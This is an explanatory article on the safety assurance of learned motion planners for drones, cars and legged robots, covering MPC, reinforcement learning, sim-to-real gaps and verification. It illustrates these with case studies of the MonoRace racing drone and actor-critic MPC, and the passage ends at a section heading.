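# Safety assurance of learned motion planning in autonomous drones, self-driving cars and legged robots

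## What a learned motion planner is and what it means to assure one

A motion planner is the part of an autonomous machine that chooses its path and speed, or its motor commands, for the next few moments. In a self-driving car, it decides whether to brake behind a cyclist or pull out and pass. In a racing drone, it sets thrust and rotation many times a second, and in a walking robot, it picks footholds or joint movements. Engineers traditionally write planners by hand, based on the physics of the machine, but many now train a neural network instead, using recorded data or many attempts in a simulator. Nobody writes down the rule the trained network follows, and it is hard to work out that rule by inspecting the network.

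Assurance means giving people good grounds to trust such a machine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the aim as justified confidence in a system's correctness and safety at design time, in deployment and through every later change.

The planner receives a state estimate from sensors and perception software, which compute the machine's position, speed and attitude. Low-level controllers then turn the planner's commands into motor currents. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how simulators differ from real robots, points out that real robots rarely accept raw force commands from a policy. Manufacturers put firmware in between, often closed to outsiders, which applies its own filters and limits. The machine may therefore not move as the planner commanded, so evidence about the commands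 is not enough to establish how it will move.

### The machine as an equation

Control engineers divide time into short steps and number them k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a tutorial on controllers that learn from data, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the motion of a machine as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state, a list of numbers that describes the machine at step k, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The control input u(k) is the planner's command, such as a steering angle and a braking force. The disturbance w(k) represents gusts, bumps and other influences outside the planner's control. The function f, called the dynamics, determines the next state from these three inputs.

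A separate equation, y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), describes the sensors. The function h gives the measurement y(k) in terms of the true state x(k) and the measurement noise v(k). The planner receives only y, or an estimate of x that other software computes from a series of measurements.

Nobody knows f exactly either. Designers work with an approximation, the model, and often treat whatever it misses as part of w. A planner can thus go wrong because its model predicts badly from a correct starting state, or because its estimate of the starting state is wrong. Much published work on safe learning deals only with bad prediction. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, say that their review assumes direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state and neglects the problem of estimating it.

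### Planning by repeated optimisation

Model predictive control (MPC) solves a small planning problem afresh at every step. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as a constrained optimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the computer chooses a sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} to

minimise V(x_N) + ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1})

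subject to x₀ = x(k), x_{i+1} = f̂(x_i, u_i) and g(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0

The horizon N is the number of steps the plan covers. The stage cost ℓ penalizes things such as straying from the lane or using energy at each step. The terminal cost V represents the costs beyond the horizon. The constraints require the plan to start from the present state, follow the model f̂ and stay within limits g, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from an obstacle. Designers often also require the plan to end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, because a plan that covers only two seconds can otherwise lead to a state from which the machine cannot stay safe.

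The machine applies only the first input, u₀. It then measures its state and solves the whole problem again, so that the next plan accounts for small deviations from the last one.

MPC is appealing for safety because the limits are written into the problem, where an engineer can read and change them. Reiter and colleagues note that MPC can guarantee that a machine respects its constraints, but the guarantee applies to a particular model. In practice, the solver may take an unpredictable amount of time for nonlinear machines, and it may find that no plan satisfies every constraint. Many working controllers therefore replace strict limits with heavy penalties for violating them, which lets the solver return the least bad plan.

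### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of the computation before the machine sets off. It trains a policy, a rule that turns what the machine observes into an action. In modern robotics the policy is usually a neural network, which takes a short and predictable time to run.

Training needs a reward r, a number that the designer's formula computes at each step. The formula might add points for progress along the track and subtract points for a crash. The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total, r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A value function estimates the discounted total that the policy will collect from a given state onward.

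Actor-critic training learns the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) at the same time. Suppose the critic values the current state at 10, and the actor tries an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state the critic values at 8. With γ = 0.9, the outcome is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 1.8 less than the critic's estimate. In a common version, the algorithm then lowers that estimate and makes the actor less likely to repeat the action in that state. It repeats this process many times, usually in simulation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular actor-critic method, also limits how much any single update can change the policy.

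This procedure does not rule out crashes. Schoellig and colleagues write that actor-critic methods need extremely large amounts of data and "come without any safety guarantees". Part of the problem is that the procedure maximizes expected reward. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points and cutting a corner adds one chance in 100,000 of crashing, the extra risk lowers the expected reward by 0.01 points. Cutting any corner that gains more than 0.01 points therefore raises the expected reward. A designer can raise the penalty, but Reiter and colleagues observe that value functions are particularly hard to learn when large losses are rare.

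Reiter and colleagues list 17 studies that compare MPC and RL on practical problems. Where the model was known, most authors reported that MPC did better, though its cost advantage was below 4% in two of the studies and 16% in another. Some authors found RL better where the model was poor, but they had not tried the versions of MPC that allow for model error. The studies compare performance on tasks as different as heating buildings and parking cars. They do not show that optimisation is better in general, or settle which method is safer.

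### Ways of joining the two

Since MPC needs a good model and RL does not enforce constraints, many designs use both. Safety then depends heavily on which component acts on the command last.

In what Reiter and colleagues call a hierarchical arrangement, a network chooses the objective or the reference path for MPC. The network runs before the solver starts, so it doesn't make the optimisation harder, and the constraints still apply whatever goal it picks. That protection weakens if training may also alter the model or the constraints inside the MPC, because the training algorithm then changes them to improve the score. Their survey warns that safety and explainability can be lost as a result.

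A network can instead run alongside MPC and correct its output. This is simple to build because training does not have to pass through the optimisation. But MPC's command may already be at the limit of what is safe, and a correction added afterwards can make it unsafe. Reiter and colleagues list potentially unsafe actions as the drawback of this design.

MPC can also plan with a learned model. A neural dynamics model is a network that predicts the machine's next state from its present state and action. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common form in which the model is a sum, f̂ = f̂ₙ + f̂ₗ, where f̂ₙ is a nominal model from physics and f̂ₗ is a network that learns what the physics leaves out. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted next state and the recorded one. Predictions tend to be good where the data were plentiful, but may not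 be out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in the data. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that noise and shifts in the data can easily mislead networks that forecast the movements of road users. In one remedy it describes, the network predicts only steering and acceleration, and a physical model computes the path from them, which keeps the forecast physically possible, though it may still be wrong.

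Finally, MPC or another safety filter can check an already trained policy. A safety filter is a runtime component that passes the policy's action if it keeps the machine safe and otherwise changes it. Because the filter acts last, the policy can be opaque. Filtering lowers performance, however, because a policy trained without the filter has not learned to allow for its interventions. Reiter and colleagues question whether training the MPC directly might be more effective.

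MPC is sometimes used only in training. A network learns to copy the plans of a slow MPC that enforces constraints explicitly, and then plans without it. The network is faster but does not enforce those constraints itself, so assuring that its plans satisfy them depends on showing that its copying errors stay small.

### A car on a slippery road

A wrong model can make a planner underestimate the distance a car needs to stop. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a planner that uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² computes a stopping distance of 400/16 = 25 m. On a road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m.

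Suppose the planner is tuned to favour progress and so begins full braking exactly 25 m from a stationary lorry. If the brakes give only 5 m/s², the car hits the lorry at about 12 m/s. Solving the problem again at every step does not help. A tenth of a second after braking begins, the speed is 19.5 m/s instead of the predicted 19.2, and just over 23 m remain. According to the planner's model, the car now needs almost 24 m to stop, so the optimisation has no solution, and the brakes are already fully on.

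After a tenth of a second, the predicted and actual positions differ by 1.5 cm, but over the whole stop the error in distance is 15 m. A model that predicts the next step well, the usual training measure, may still be useless for predicting whether the car will stop in time.

A planner can also have the right model but a wrong state estimate. Suppose the road is dry and the car can brake at 8 m/s², but it estimates its speed as 18 m/s when it is actually travelling at 20 m/s. It computes a stopping distance of 20.25 m but needs 25 m. If it starts braking 20.25 m from the lorry, it hits the lorry at nearly 9 m/s. Even a perfect dynamics model would not have prevented this collision, nor would a perfect speed sensor have prevented the one on the slippery road.

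A cautious planner that always assumes braking of 5 m/s² stops safely on both roads, but on the dry one it begins braking 15 m earlier than necessary. Schoellig and colleagues simulate a subtler version, in which a car with a learned terrain model crosses bumpy ground under a speed limit. The planner subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated uncertainty from the limit. Without this margin, the car broke the speed limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the violations but made the journey less efficient. Adding measurements from the unsampled stretch of terrain then recovered some of that efficiency with no violations.

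This works only if the reported uncertainty is accurate. In a companion example on the same terrain, the tutorial shows that a model built on wrong structural assumptions can make wrong predictions and understate their uncertainty, which leaves the margin too small where the car most needs it.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Most learned planners train in a simulator, which is also a model. Aljalbout and colleagues usefully divide the sim-to-real gap, which people often treat as one thing, into two parts.

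The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world. It consists mainly of a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is the average mismatch between the next states that the simulator and the world produce from the same state and action, and the perception gap is the corresponding mismatch in sensor readings. Wrong values for friction or mass contribute to the dynamics gap, as do effects that simulators commonly leave out, such as the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which weakens the motors.

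The performance gap for a given policy is |J_sim − J_real|, the absolute difference between its expected total reward J in the simulator and in the real world. This gap need not grow or shrink with the reality gap. A simulator that gives every car 8 m/s² of braking has the same reality gap on the slippery road whatever policy drives. A policy that always starts braking 50 m from the lorry stops in time both in simulation and on the real road, while one that starts at 25 m always stops in time in simulation but hits the lorry on the real road.

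Training tends to produce a policy that brakes late, because it selects for whatever scores best in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. One common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy copes with a range of machines and conditions.

Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a robust policy can transfer to the real world despite the differences. That seems right, but a small performance gap is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A policy that crashes every time in both simulation and the real world has no gap. And because J is an average, a rare, terrible failure that occurs only in the real world may hardly change J.

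### Proof, testing and protection at run time

Three kinds of evidence support a claim that a learned planner is safe, and each rests on its own assumptions.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every state in a stated set, under a stated model. A typical method computes the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can get to from given starting states within a given time, and shows that none of them is a collision. The main advantage of a proof is that it covers cases nobody thought to test. But Brunke and colleagues stress that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. If we assume that the braking car decelerates at 8 m/s², one can prove that it stops in time whenever the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/16. Allowing for an error of 1 m/s² in the braking raises the required distance at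 20 m/s from 25 m to about 29 m, which is still too short on a road where the car needs 40 m to stop.

Safety claims also vary in strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that the system always satisfies, constraints it satisfies with at least a stated probability, and constraints that the design merely encourages. A crash penalty in an RL reward is an example of the third. Researchers use the word "safety" for all three.

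Testing runs the planner, in simulation or on the road, and records what happens, so it needs no equation for the network's behaviour. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that search for failures using only the system's inputs and outputs. Testing assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use and that there are enough of them to catch rare failures. Simulated tests also assume that the simulator accurately models whatever causes the failure. Retraining yields a different policy, and the old test results support it only as far as someone can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

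Runtime protection guards against planner errors during operation. A monitor checks stated conditions, and a filter or backup controller takes over when they fail. The handover can be gradual. In *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a policy trained by RL controls a robot's locomotion while MPC, using a model with a learned correction, controls its arm. As the system's measure of its own uncertainty rises, the MPC shifts towards a conservative model and moves the arm to a safe position. Runtime protection depends on the monitor detecting a problem in time to act, and on the backup working from whatever state the machine is in at that point. For example, if the monitor detects weak brakes only once the car is braking from 25 m, it is too late. The monitor also usually relies on the same state estimate as the planner, so an error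 in a car's estimated speed may affect the safety check too.

In practice the three kinds of evidence depend on one another. For the car, a proof supplies the rule that distance must stay above v²/(2a), tests supply a value for a, and a monitor checks the rule as the car drives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which verification gives runtime protection its formal structure and testing calibrates it, and stresses that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee. If the test crew measured a only on dry asphalt, the monitor will let the car get as close as 25 m to the lorry at 20 m/s even on the wet road, where the car needs more distance to stop.

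## A racing drone flown by a neural network trained in simulation

In April 2025 a drone flown by a small neural network trained in a simulator won a race in Abu Dhabi. Its team, from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), beat 13 other autonomous entrants in a time trial and then won a knockout tournament against human champions. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and compares how its networks flew in simulation and in the hall.

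Swift, an autonomous drone, had already won head-to-head races against human champions in 2022, as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. But Swift's designers controlled the track, the hardware and the conditions, as Delft's MAVLab points out in *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*. Swift's track also had an external tracking system, according to *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025). Swift did not use it while racing, but its designers had used measurements from such a system beforehand to correct the drone's vision system.

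In Abu Dhabi, the organisers built the drones, laid out the track and banned external aids. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. Nobody could measure a drone's true position, so the teams could not directly check their state estimates.

### From one camera to four motors

The track had 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 m wide, in a hall of about 100 by 30 m. The drones weighed just under a kilogram and flew two laps, a distance of about 340 m.

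MonoRace's camera takes 90 images a second. Software crops each image around where it predicts the nearest gates will be, and a neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. Another program fits lines to the edges of the marked shape and takes their intersections as the gate's corners. The software has a map of the gates and their sizes, so it can calculate the camera's position from four or more corners. It doesn't always find enough corners, and in the fastest completed flight only 963 of 1,620 images gave a position.

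The IMU covers the gaps. An extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining uncertain measurements, uses the measured accelerations and rotations to predict the drone's state. When the camera supplies a position, the filter moves its prediction towards it, and moves it further if the camera's expected error is small. Bahnam and colleagues model the variance of that error as

σ² = 0.02 d² / (N_c² N_g)

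where d is the distance to the gate in metres, N_c the number of corners and N_g the number of gates in view. For four corners of one gate 8 m away, σ is 0.28 m. At 4 m it is 0.14 m.

In the team's simulations, each image also reached the filter 17 milliseconds late, and a drone at top speed travels nearly half a metre in that time. The filter therefore corrects its estimate for the moment when the camera took the image, then reapplies the later IMU readings. In simulation, this cut the typical position error from 0.29 m to 0.10 m.

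The policy receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position, velocity and attitude relative to the next gate, the speeds of its motors and the location of the gate after that. It has three layers of 64 units, with roughly 10,000 adjustable weights in total, and runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller. Its four outputs are the motor commands, whereas Swift's policy chose a total thrust and rates of rotation, which a conventional controller converted into motor commands. Removing that controller reduces delay and gives the policy the motors' full range. It also leaves no constraint or safety filter to check the commands.

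### Training on drones that differ from the real one

The team trained its policies with the actor-critic method PPO. The simulator calculates thrust, drag, rotation and the lag of the motors from equations whose coefficients the team fitted to data from fast flights. Most of the reward is for progress, which the simulator computes at each step as

λ min(d(k−1) − d(k), v_max Δt)

Here d(k) is the distance to the centre of the next gate, Δt is the step length and λ is the weight. The team trained the cautious networks with v_max set to 10 m/s, so approaching a gate faster than that earned no extra progress reward. Other terms penalize crossing a gate off-centre, letting the next gate leave the camera's view, and crashing.

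An early policy switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum power. The simulator did not model motor temperature, and the real motors overheated, so Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands.

The Delft team had earlier met a wider version of this problem. According to the European Space Agency, whose researchers first developed such networks for spacecraft, the team began by training networks to copy mathematically optimal flights (ESA, 2025). These networks worked perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones. Robin Ferede, a member of the team, said that the gap between simulation and reality remained however much they improved the model.

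The simulator's model of the drone will be wrong, so the team used domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated flight, the simulator draws new values for the drone's physical parameters from a range around the fitted ones. The team trained several networks with different ranges and named each after its fastest two-lap time in real flight, rounded down to whole seconds. M16 was the fastest and M23 the most reliable.

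| Training setting | M16 | M17 | M23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust coefficient | ±15% | ±40% | ±50% |
| Maximum motor speed | ±15% | ±33% | ±40% |
| Motor response time (25 ms) | ±30% | ±50% | ±55% |
| Width of most gate openings | 0.55 m | 0.45 m | 0.40 m |

These ranges are wider than they look, because thrust is roughly proportional to the thrust coefficient times the square of the motor speed. The weakest drone possible in M23's training had 0.5 × 0.6² = 18% of the nominal maximum thrust, compared with 0.85 × 0.85² = 61% for M16. A policy that must also get a weak drone round the track has to leave room for slow turns, which makes it slower on a strong drone.

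The gate widths provide a second margin. The simulator treats the drone as a point and counts a crash if that point strays outside the opening. M23 therefore learned to stay within 0.20 m of the centre, while the edge of a real opening is 0.75 m away. The remaining 0.55 m must cover half the drone's width and any error in the state estimate. The corresponding margin for M16 was about 0.48 m at most gates.

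### Good predictions of lap time, poor ones of crashes

M16 completed the two laps in 16.56 s, averaging about 20 m/s, and the drone's highest speed on the track was 28.23 m/s. M23 took about seven seconds longer but completed 38 of its 43 real flights (88.4%). M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven.

With so few flights, these percentages could be some way from the true rates. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, includes every success rate p that satisfies

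|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of flights. For M23 the interval runs from 76 to 95%, and for M17 from 36 to 92%. The flights are thus compatible with M17 being as reliable as M23. Even for M23 they leave open whether it fails one flight in four or one in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that a network completes at least 99% of its flights, a team would need about 300 flights in a row without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

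The calculation also assumes that every flight has the same chance of success, which is doubtful because the team was repairing and changing the system throughout. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's mishaps to hardware or development problems, so a finished version might do better than 88%, though the flights don't show by how much.

Simulated flights are much cheaper than real ones. The team flew each network 100 times in simulation, varying every parameter by up to 30%. Each network completed roughly 90% of its flights, and M16 completed 94%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. The crash rates matched less well, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to the simulator not accurately modeling errors in the vision-based state estimate.

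M23's figures of about 90% in simulation and 88.4% in reality are close, but they don't contradict this because they count different kinds of failure. A simulated flight fails when the policy can't handle the simulated drone drawn for that flight. The failures the team describes in the hall came largely from sensors, cables and state estimates, none of which the simulator varied. A better or worse camera cable would have changed the real figure but not the simulated one.

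Lap times avoid this problem because they exist only for completed flights, so the comparison excludes flights in which the state estimate failed badly. The remaining times depend mainly on thrust, drag and the policy's choices, which the simulator represents well. Measurements from M16's fastest flight support this. The forces on the drone differed substantially from the nominal model and sometimes went outside the 30% range, yet the policy kept control.

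Domain randomisation covered much of the dynamics gap but left most of the perception gap, in Aljalbout and colleagues' terms. Adding more simulated flights of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error in the estimate. Statistical methods can use a few real trials to correct simulated results, but they work well only when the simulated drone tends to fail in the same situations as the real one.

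### What went wrong in flight

The most instructive crashes began with bad accelerometer readings. The policy could produce a thrust of 7 g, and vibration in the frame pushed the readings past the sensor's limit of 16 g. The sensor then often produced erratic values, which caused the Kalman filter to miscalculate the drone's speed and position, and the policy steered by those wrong estimates. This happened mainly in the split-S, where the drone passes through an upper gate and dives back through the one below it in the opposite direction.

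To fix this, the team added a check that compares the measured acceleration with the acceleration that the simulator's equations predict for the current motor speeds. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction and gives more weight to the camera. When the team added this check and reran the filter on data from one crash, the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it had hit.

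M17 crashed on two of its four flights without the repair and on none of three with it. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if the repair made no difference, both crashes would fall among the four flights without it 29% of the time. The replayed data are more convincing because they show the mechanism at work.

The check is a runtime protection that catches only errors above its threshold. An error of 20 m/s² would go undetected. If it lasted a tenth of a second, the estimated speed would be wrong by 2 m/s, and the estimated position would then drift by 20 cm every tenth of a second until the camera corrected it. The backup also assumes that the model is right, but a damaged propeller would make the predicted acceleration wrong just when the filter depends on it.

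A second group of failures came from the camera. Its long cable bent under hard acceleration and touched other electronics, and the interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes, one of them after the camera failed completely. In the other, with 75% of the images corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

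Another drone completed both laps with half its images corrupted. Bahnam and colleagues attribute this to several checks that reject bad data. The image network finds no gates in the damaged areas, a matching step discards corners that don't fit the expected shape, and the filter ignores positions too far from its own prediction. The last check could backfire if the filter's position is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is small, because the filter may then reject the measurement that would correct it. This is presumably one reason the accelerometer repair also increases the filter's estimated uncertainty.

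Crashes could also change the camera's angle, because it sat on a flexible mount. An error of 2° shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 m away by about 35 cm. To correct for this, the team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks and then search for the camera angles that best aligned the mapped gates with those in the images. In ten simulated tests with random errors of up to 2°, this method recovered the angles with average errors of 0.14° to 0.71°, depending on the angle.

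None of these failures is unique to learned policies. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came third in the time trial, a drone that used MPC to follow a precomputed path. Its best time in the final was 36.8 s. When the team raised the planned top speed from about 12 to 14 m/s, the drone's average distance from its path grew from 0.35 to 0.46 m, and it hit a gate on the second lap.

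That team also struggled with state estimation. Using the gates to correct the visual position estimate reduced the average error from 1.04 to 0.56 m, which is still large for an opening 1.5 m wide. The gate detector was unreliable when the team arrived, partly because the hall looked different from the training tracks. Short camera exposures reduced blur but made the images too dark for good detection. Putting MPC behind a learned policy, as actor-critic MPC does, can enforce limits on thrust but doesn't correct errors in the position estimate.

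The collision in the race between four autonomous drones had a different cause. MonoRace's drone took off first, caught up with slower drones it was about to lap, and flew into one. None of the policy's 24 inputs described other drones, so even a perfect state estimate would not have prevented the collision. According to Azhari and colleagues, no team had implemented collision avoidance. Two of the four drones crashed out of that race, and none of the four finished a second race.

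### The untimed final and the next season

The knockout tournament is weaker evidence of reliability than the victory suggests. MonoRace's official times were 17.18 s in the quarter-final and 16.59 s in the semi-final, which was the flight that the drone's own timing put at 16.56 s. Both human opponents in those rounds have an X in place of a time, as do both finalists in the final.

An X probably means the drone did not finish. Azhari and colleagues' drone has one for its quarter-final, and their own log shows it passed only 8 of 22 gates. But Ferede told ESA that in the final "our drone crossed the finish line first", and the organisers' release on Business Wire said it "outpaced" the top human pilot. Perhaps both drones crashed and TU Delft's flew further, or perhaps the timing failed. The published accounts name the same winner but don't explain how the judges decided, so the final can't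 count as a completed flight.

The drone was fast enough to win. In the heat for third place, the quicker of two human pilots took 19.14 s. The policy M17 flew the quarter-final, but a different policy, M16, which the team had retrained from M17, flew the next two rounds, including the final. M17's seven flights are therefore only indirect evidence about M16, which was trained with thrust and motor-speed ranges less than half as wide.

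At the next championship, in January 2026, the human world champion, Minchan Kim, beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. They had won four heats each when the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 s, by TII Racing, and TU Delft's best as 12.832 s.

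Flying several drones in the same race remained difficult. TU Delft won the main multi-drone race this time, but *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a four-drone race in which two drones clipped gates almost immediately, another spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and disturbances from a nearby drone can affect the sensors, after which the drone loses control. Al Shehhi said the team trains its models with disturbances but sometimes discovers a problem only after the flight.

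## A racing drone whose learned network sets the goals of a model predictive controller

MonoRace's network commanded the motors directly, with no safety filter. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead placed an optimiser between the network and the motors. In their design, actor-critic MPC, the network sets the drone's goals for the next few moments and MPC computes the thrust that best meets them. Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023), in *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, compared this hybrid with a plain network and with plain MPC in simulation, then flew it on a real racing drone at up to 21 m/s.

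### A network that writes the cost function

MPC for racing usually follows a path another program has computed in advance. This works badly when the drone is flying at its limits, because a drone that has strayed from the path may do better on a new one. The real aims, passing gates and not crashing, are hard to write as the smooth cost function the solver needs, so Actor-critic MPC learns the cost function.

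At each control step, the network receives the drone's velocity and attitude and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates. It outputs coefficients Q_k and p_k for every step k of the plan. MPC then minimises

J = Σ_{k=0}^{N} ( z_kᵀ Q_k z_k + p_kᵀ z_k )

where z_k lists the predicted state x_k and the input u_k. The plan must obey the drone's equations of motion and the limits on each rotor's thrust.

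The matrix Q_k is diagonal, so each number z in the list adds qz² + pz to the cost. This term is lowest at z = −p/(2q). With q = 1 and p = 10, the minimum is at −5. With q = 2 and p = 20, it is still at −5, but the same deviation from it raises the cost by twice as much. The network can therefore set both a target for each speed or attitude and the weight given to meeting it.

The whole policy is

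u_k ~ 𝒩( diffMPC(x_k, Q(s_k), p(s_k)), Σ )

Here s_k is the observation, diffMPC is the first control input in the solver's plan, and 𝒩 is a normal distribution whose spread Σ makes the drone try different actions during training. In flight, the drone applies that control input without the random part. Only s_k includes the gates; the solver receives the drone's state and the coefficients, but no map of the gates.

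### Training through the solver

The reward is 10 points for passing a gate, −10 for a collision, and otherwise the progress towards the next gate minus a small penalty for rotating. In each round of the usual actor-critic loop, the simulated drone flies with the current network and solver, then PPO adjusts the network using the critic's estimates and refits the critic to the drone's rewards.

The network outputs coefficients, but the reward depends on the actions the solver computes from them, so PPO has to work back through the solver to adjust the network. A differentiable MPC makes this possible by also calculating how its answer would change if the coefficients changed slightly. Suppose the solver minimises qu² + pu for a single input u between −1 and 1. With q = 1 and p = 1, the answer is u = −0.5, and raising p by 0.1 lowers it to −0.55. If a higher u would have earned more reward,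 backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to lower p.

For a full plan, the solver uses the conditions that hold at the optimum. If these are F(w, θ) = 0, where w is the solution with its constraint multipliers and θ the coefficients, then

∂w/∂θ = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

This gives the gradient without retracing every iteration of the solver. It doesn't help when an input is at its limit. With p = 3 in the small example, the best u would be −1.5 without the limit, so the solver returns −1, and a slight change in p doesn't change that output.

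The critic and the solver cover different stretches of time. In the real flights, the plan had a horizon of two steps, and the drone computed a new command every 20 milliseconds. If the steps of the plan are equally long, it looks 40 milliseconds ahead, or 0.8 m at 20 m/s. Everything later must enter through the coefficients. An ideal plan would minimise the cost of all future steps, which splits into two parts:

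Σ_{k=0}^{∞} ℓ(x_k, u_k) = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} ℓ(x_k, u_k) − V(x_N)

The critic's value function V estimates the reward still to come after step N. Training should therefore push the last coefficients, Q_N and p_N, towards a local approximation of −V, where the minus sign turns reward into cost. Romero and colleagues checked this on a simple hovering task. A single linear layer could accurately predict the learned coefficients from the critic's slope and curvature, but the same method failed on random data. The critic runs only in training, so a drone in flight depends on how well the network has learned the critic's estimates.

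### Three controllers in simulation

The comparison used two simple tracks, one horizontal and one vertical, and a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics than the one used for training. The plain network was trained under the same conditions as the hybrid. Plain MPC followed a precomputed time-optimal path. The figures are success rates, with average speeds in brackets.

| Controller | Horizontal | Vertical | Vertical with gust |
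|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.8% (7.7 m/s) | 53.6% (10.6 m/s) | 6.5% (10.7 m/s) |
| Plain MPC | 64.9% (4.2 m/s) | 72.3% (4.3 m/s) | 0% (6.4 m/s) |
| Hybrid | 90.4% (6.5 m/s) | 64.5% (10.1 m/s) | 83.3% (10.8 m/s) |

In the two calm tests, each controller flew 10,000 times from random points in a cube 3 m wide. Training flights started in a cube only 1 m wide, so about 96% of the test flights began outside it. With so many flights, the random error in each percentage is at most about one point.

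Plain MPC did best in the calm vertical test because it flew slowly. A drone's rotors push only towards its top, so the fastest way down is to flip over and thrust towards the ground. Plain MPC could not follow that manoeuvre. Instead, it cut the thrust almost to zero and fell, which was safer but took much longer. On the horizontal track, the hybrid flew 16% slower than the plain network, which may account for some of its extra reliability. On the vertical track, the two flew at nearly the same speed, and the hybrid's lead was 11 points.

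The gust produced a much larger difference. It pushed the drone with a force of 1.5 times the drone's weight as the drone descended from 10 to 8 m. At 10 m/s the drone crosses that band in 0.2 s, during which the gust changes its velocity by about 3 m/s. None of the controllers had a gust in its training or its model. The hybrid and plain MPC both replan from wherever the gust leaves the drone, but plain MPC never succeeded, so replanning alone can't explain the result. The hybrid's cost also changed with the drone's new position relative to the gates, while plain MPC still had to return to its old path.

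The hybrid did better with the gust than without it. Romero and colleagues describe the wide spread of starting points only for the calm tests, so the gust flights probably began closer to the training conditions, which would explain the difference. The gust results are a fair comparison of the three controllers, but the hybrid's 83.3% success rate does not apply to gusts combined with unfamiliar starts.

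### Changed drones and real flights

In further simulations on the harder split-S track, Romero and colleagues raised the drone's mass by up to 27% and varied its inertia by up to 80% and its limits on rotation rate by up to 40% in either direction. The hybrid still succeeded more often than the plain network. They attribute this to the dynamics model inside the solver, but do not make clear whether they gave that model the new values. If they did, the test shows that an engineer can adapt the hybrid to a known change without retraining, which is less impressive than coping with a change that nobody has measured.

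Both policies were trained only on the nominal drone. MonoRace's most cautious network was trained on thrust coefficients that varied by 50%, and a plain network with similar domain randomisation might have done much better in this test. The test shows an advantage only over a network trained without randomisation, which is a weaker baseline than the networks teams now race.

The hybrid lost its advantage on the real drone. It averaged 5.40 s a lap and succeeded in 87.5% of its runs, while the plain network averaged 5.39 s and succeeded in 85.7%. These percentages match seven runs out of eight and six out of seven. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals are 53 to 98% and 49 to 97%, which are too wide to show which is more reliable. The flights also didn't include the gusts and altered masses under which the two performed differently in simulation.

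Simulation again predicted lap times better than crashes. In the realistic simulator, the hybrid's lap time was 5.24 s, within 3% of its time in real flight, but both policies succeeded in every simulated run.

### Limits on thrust do not prevent a collision

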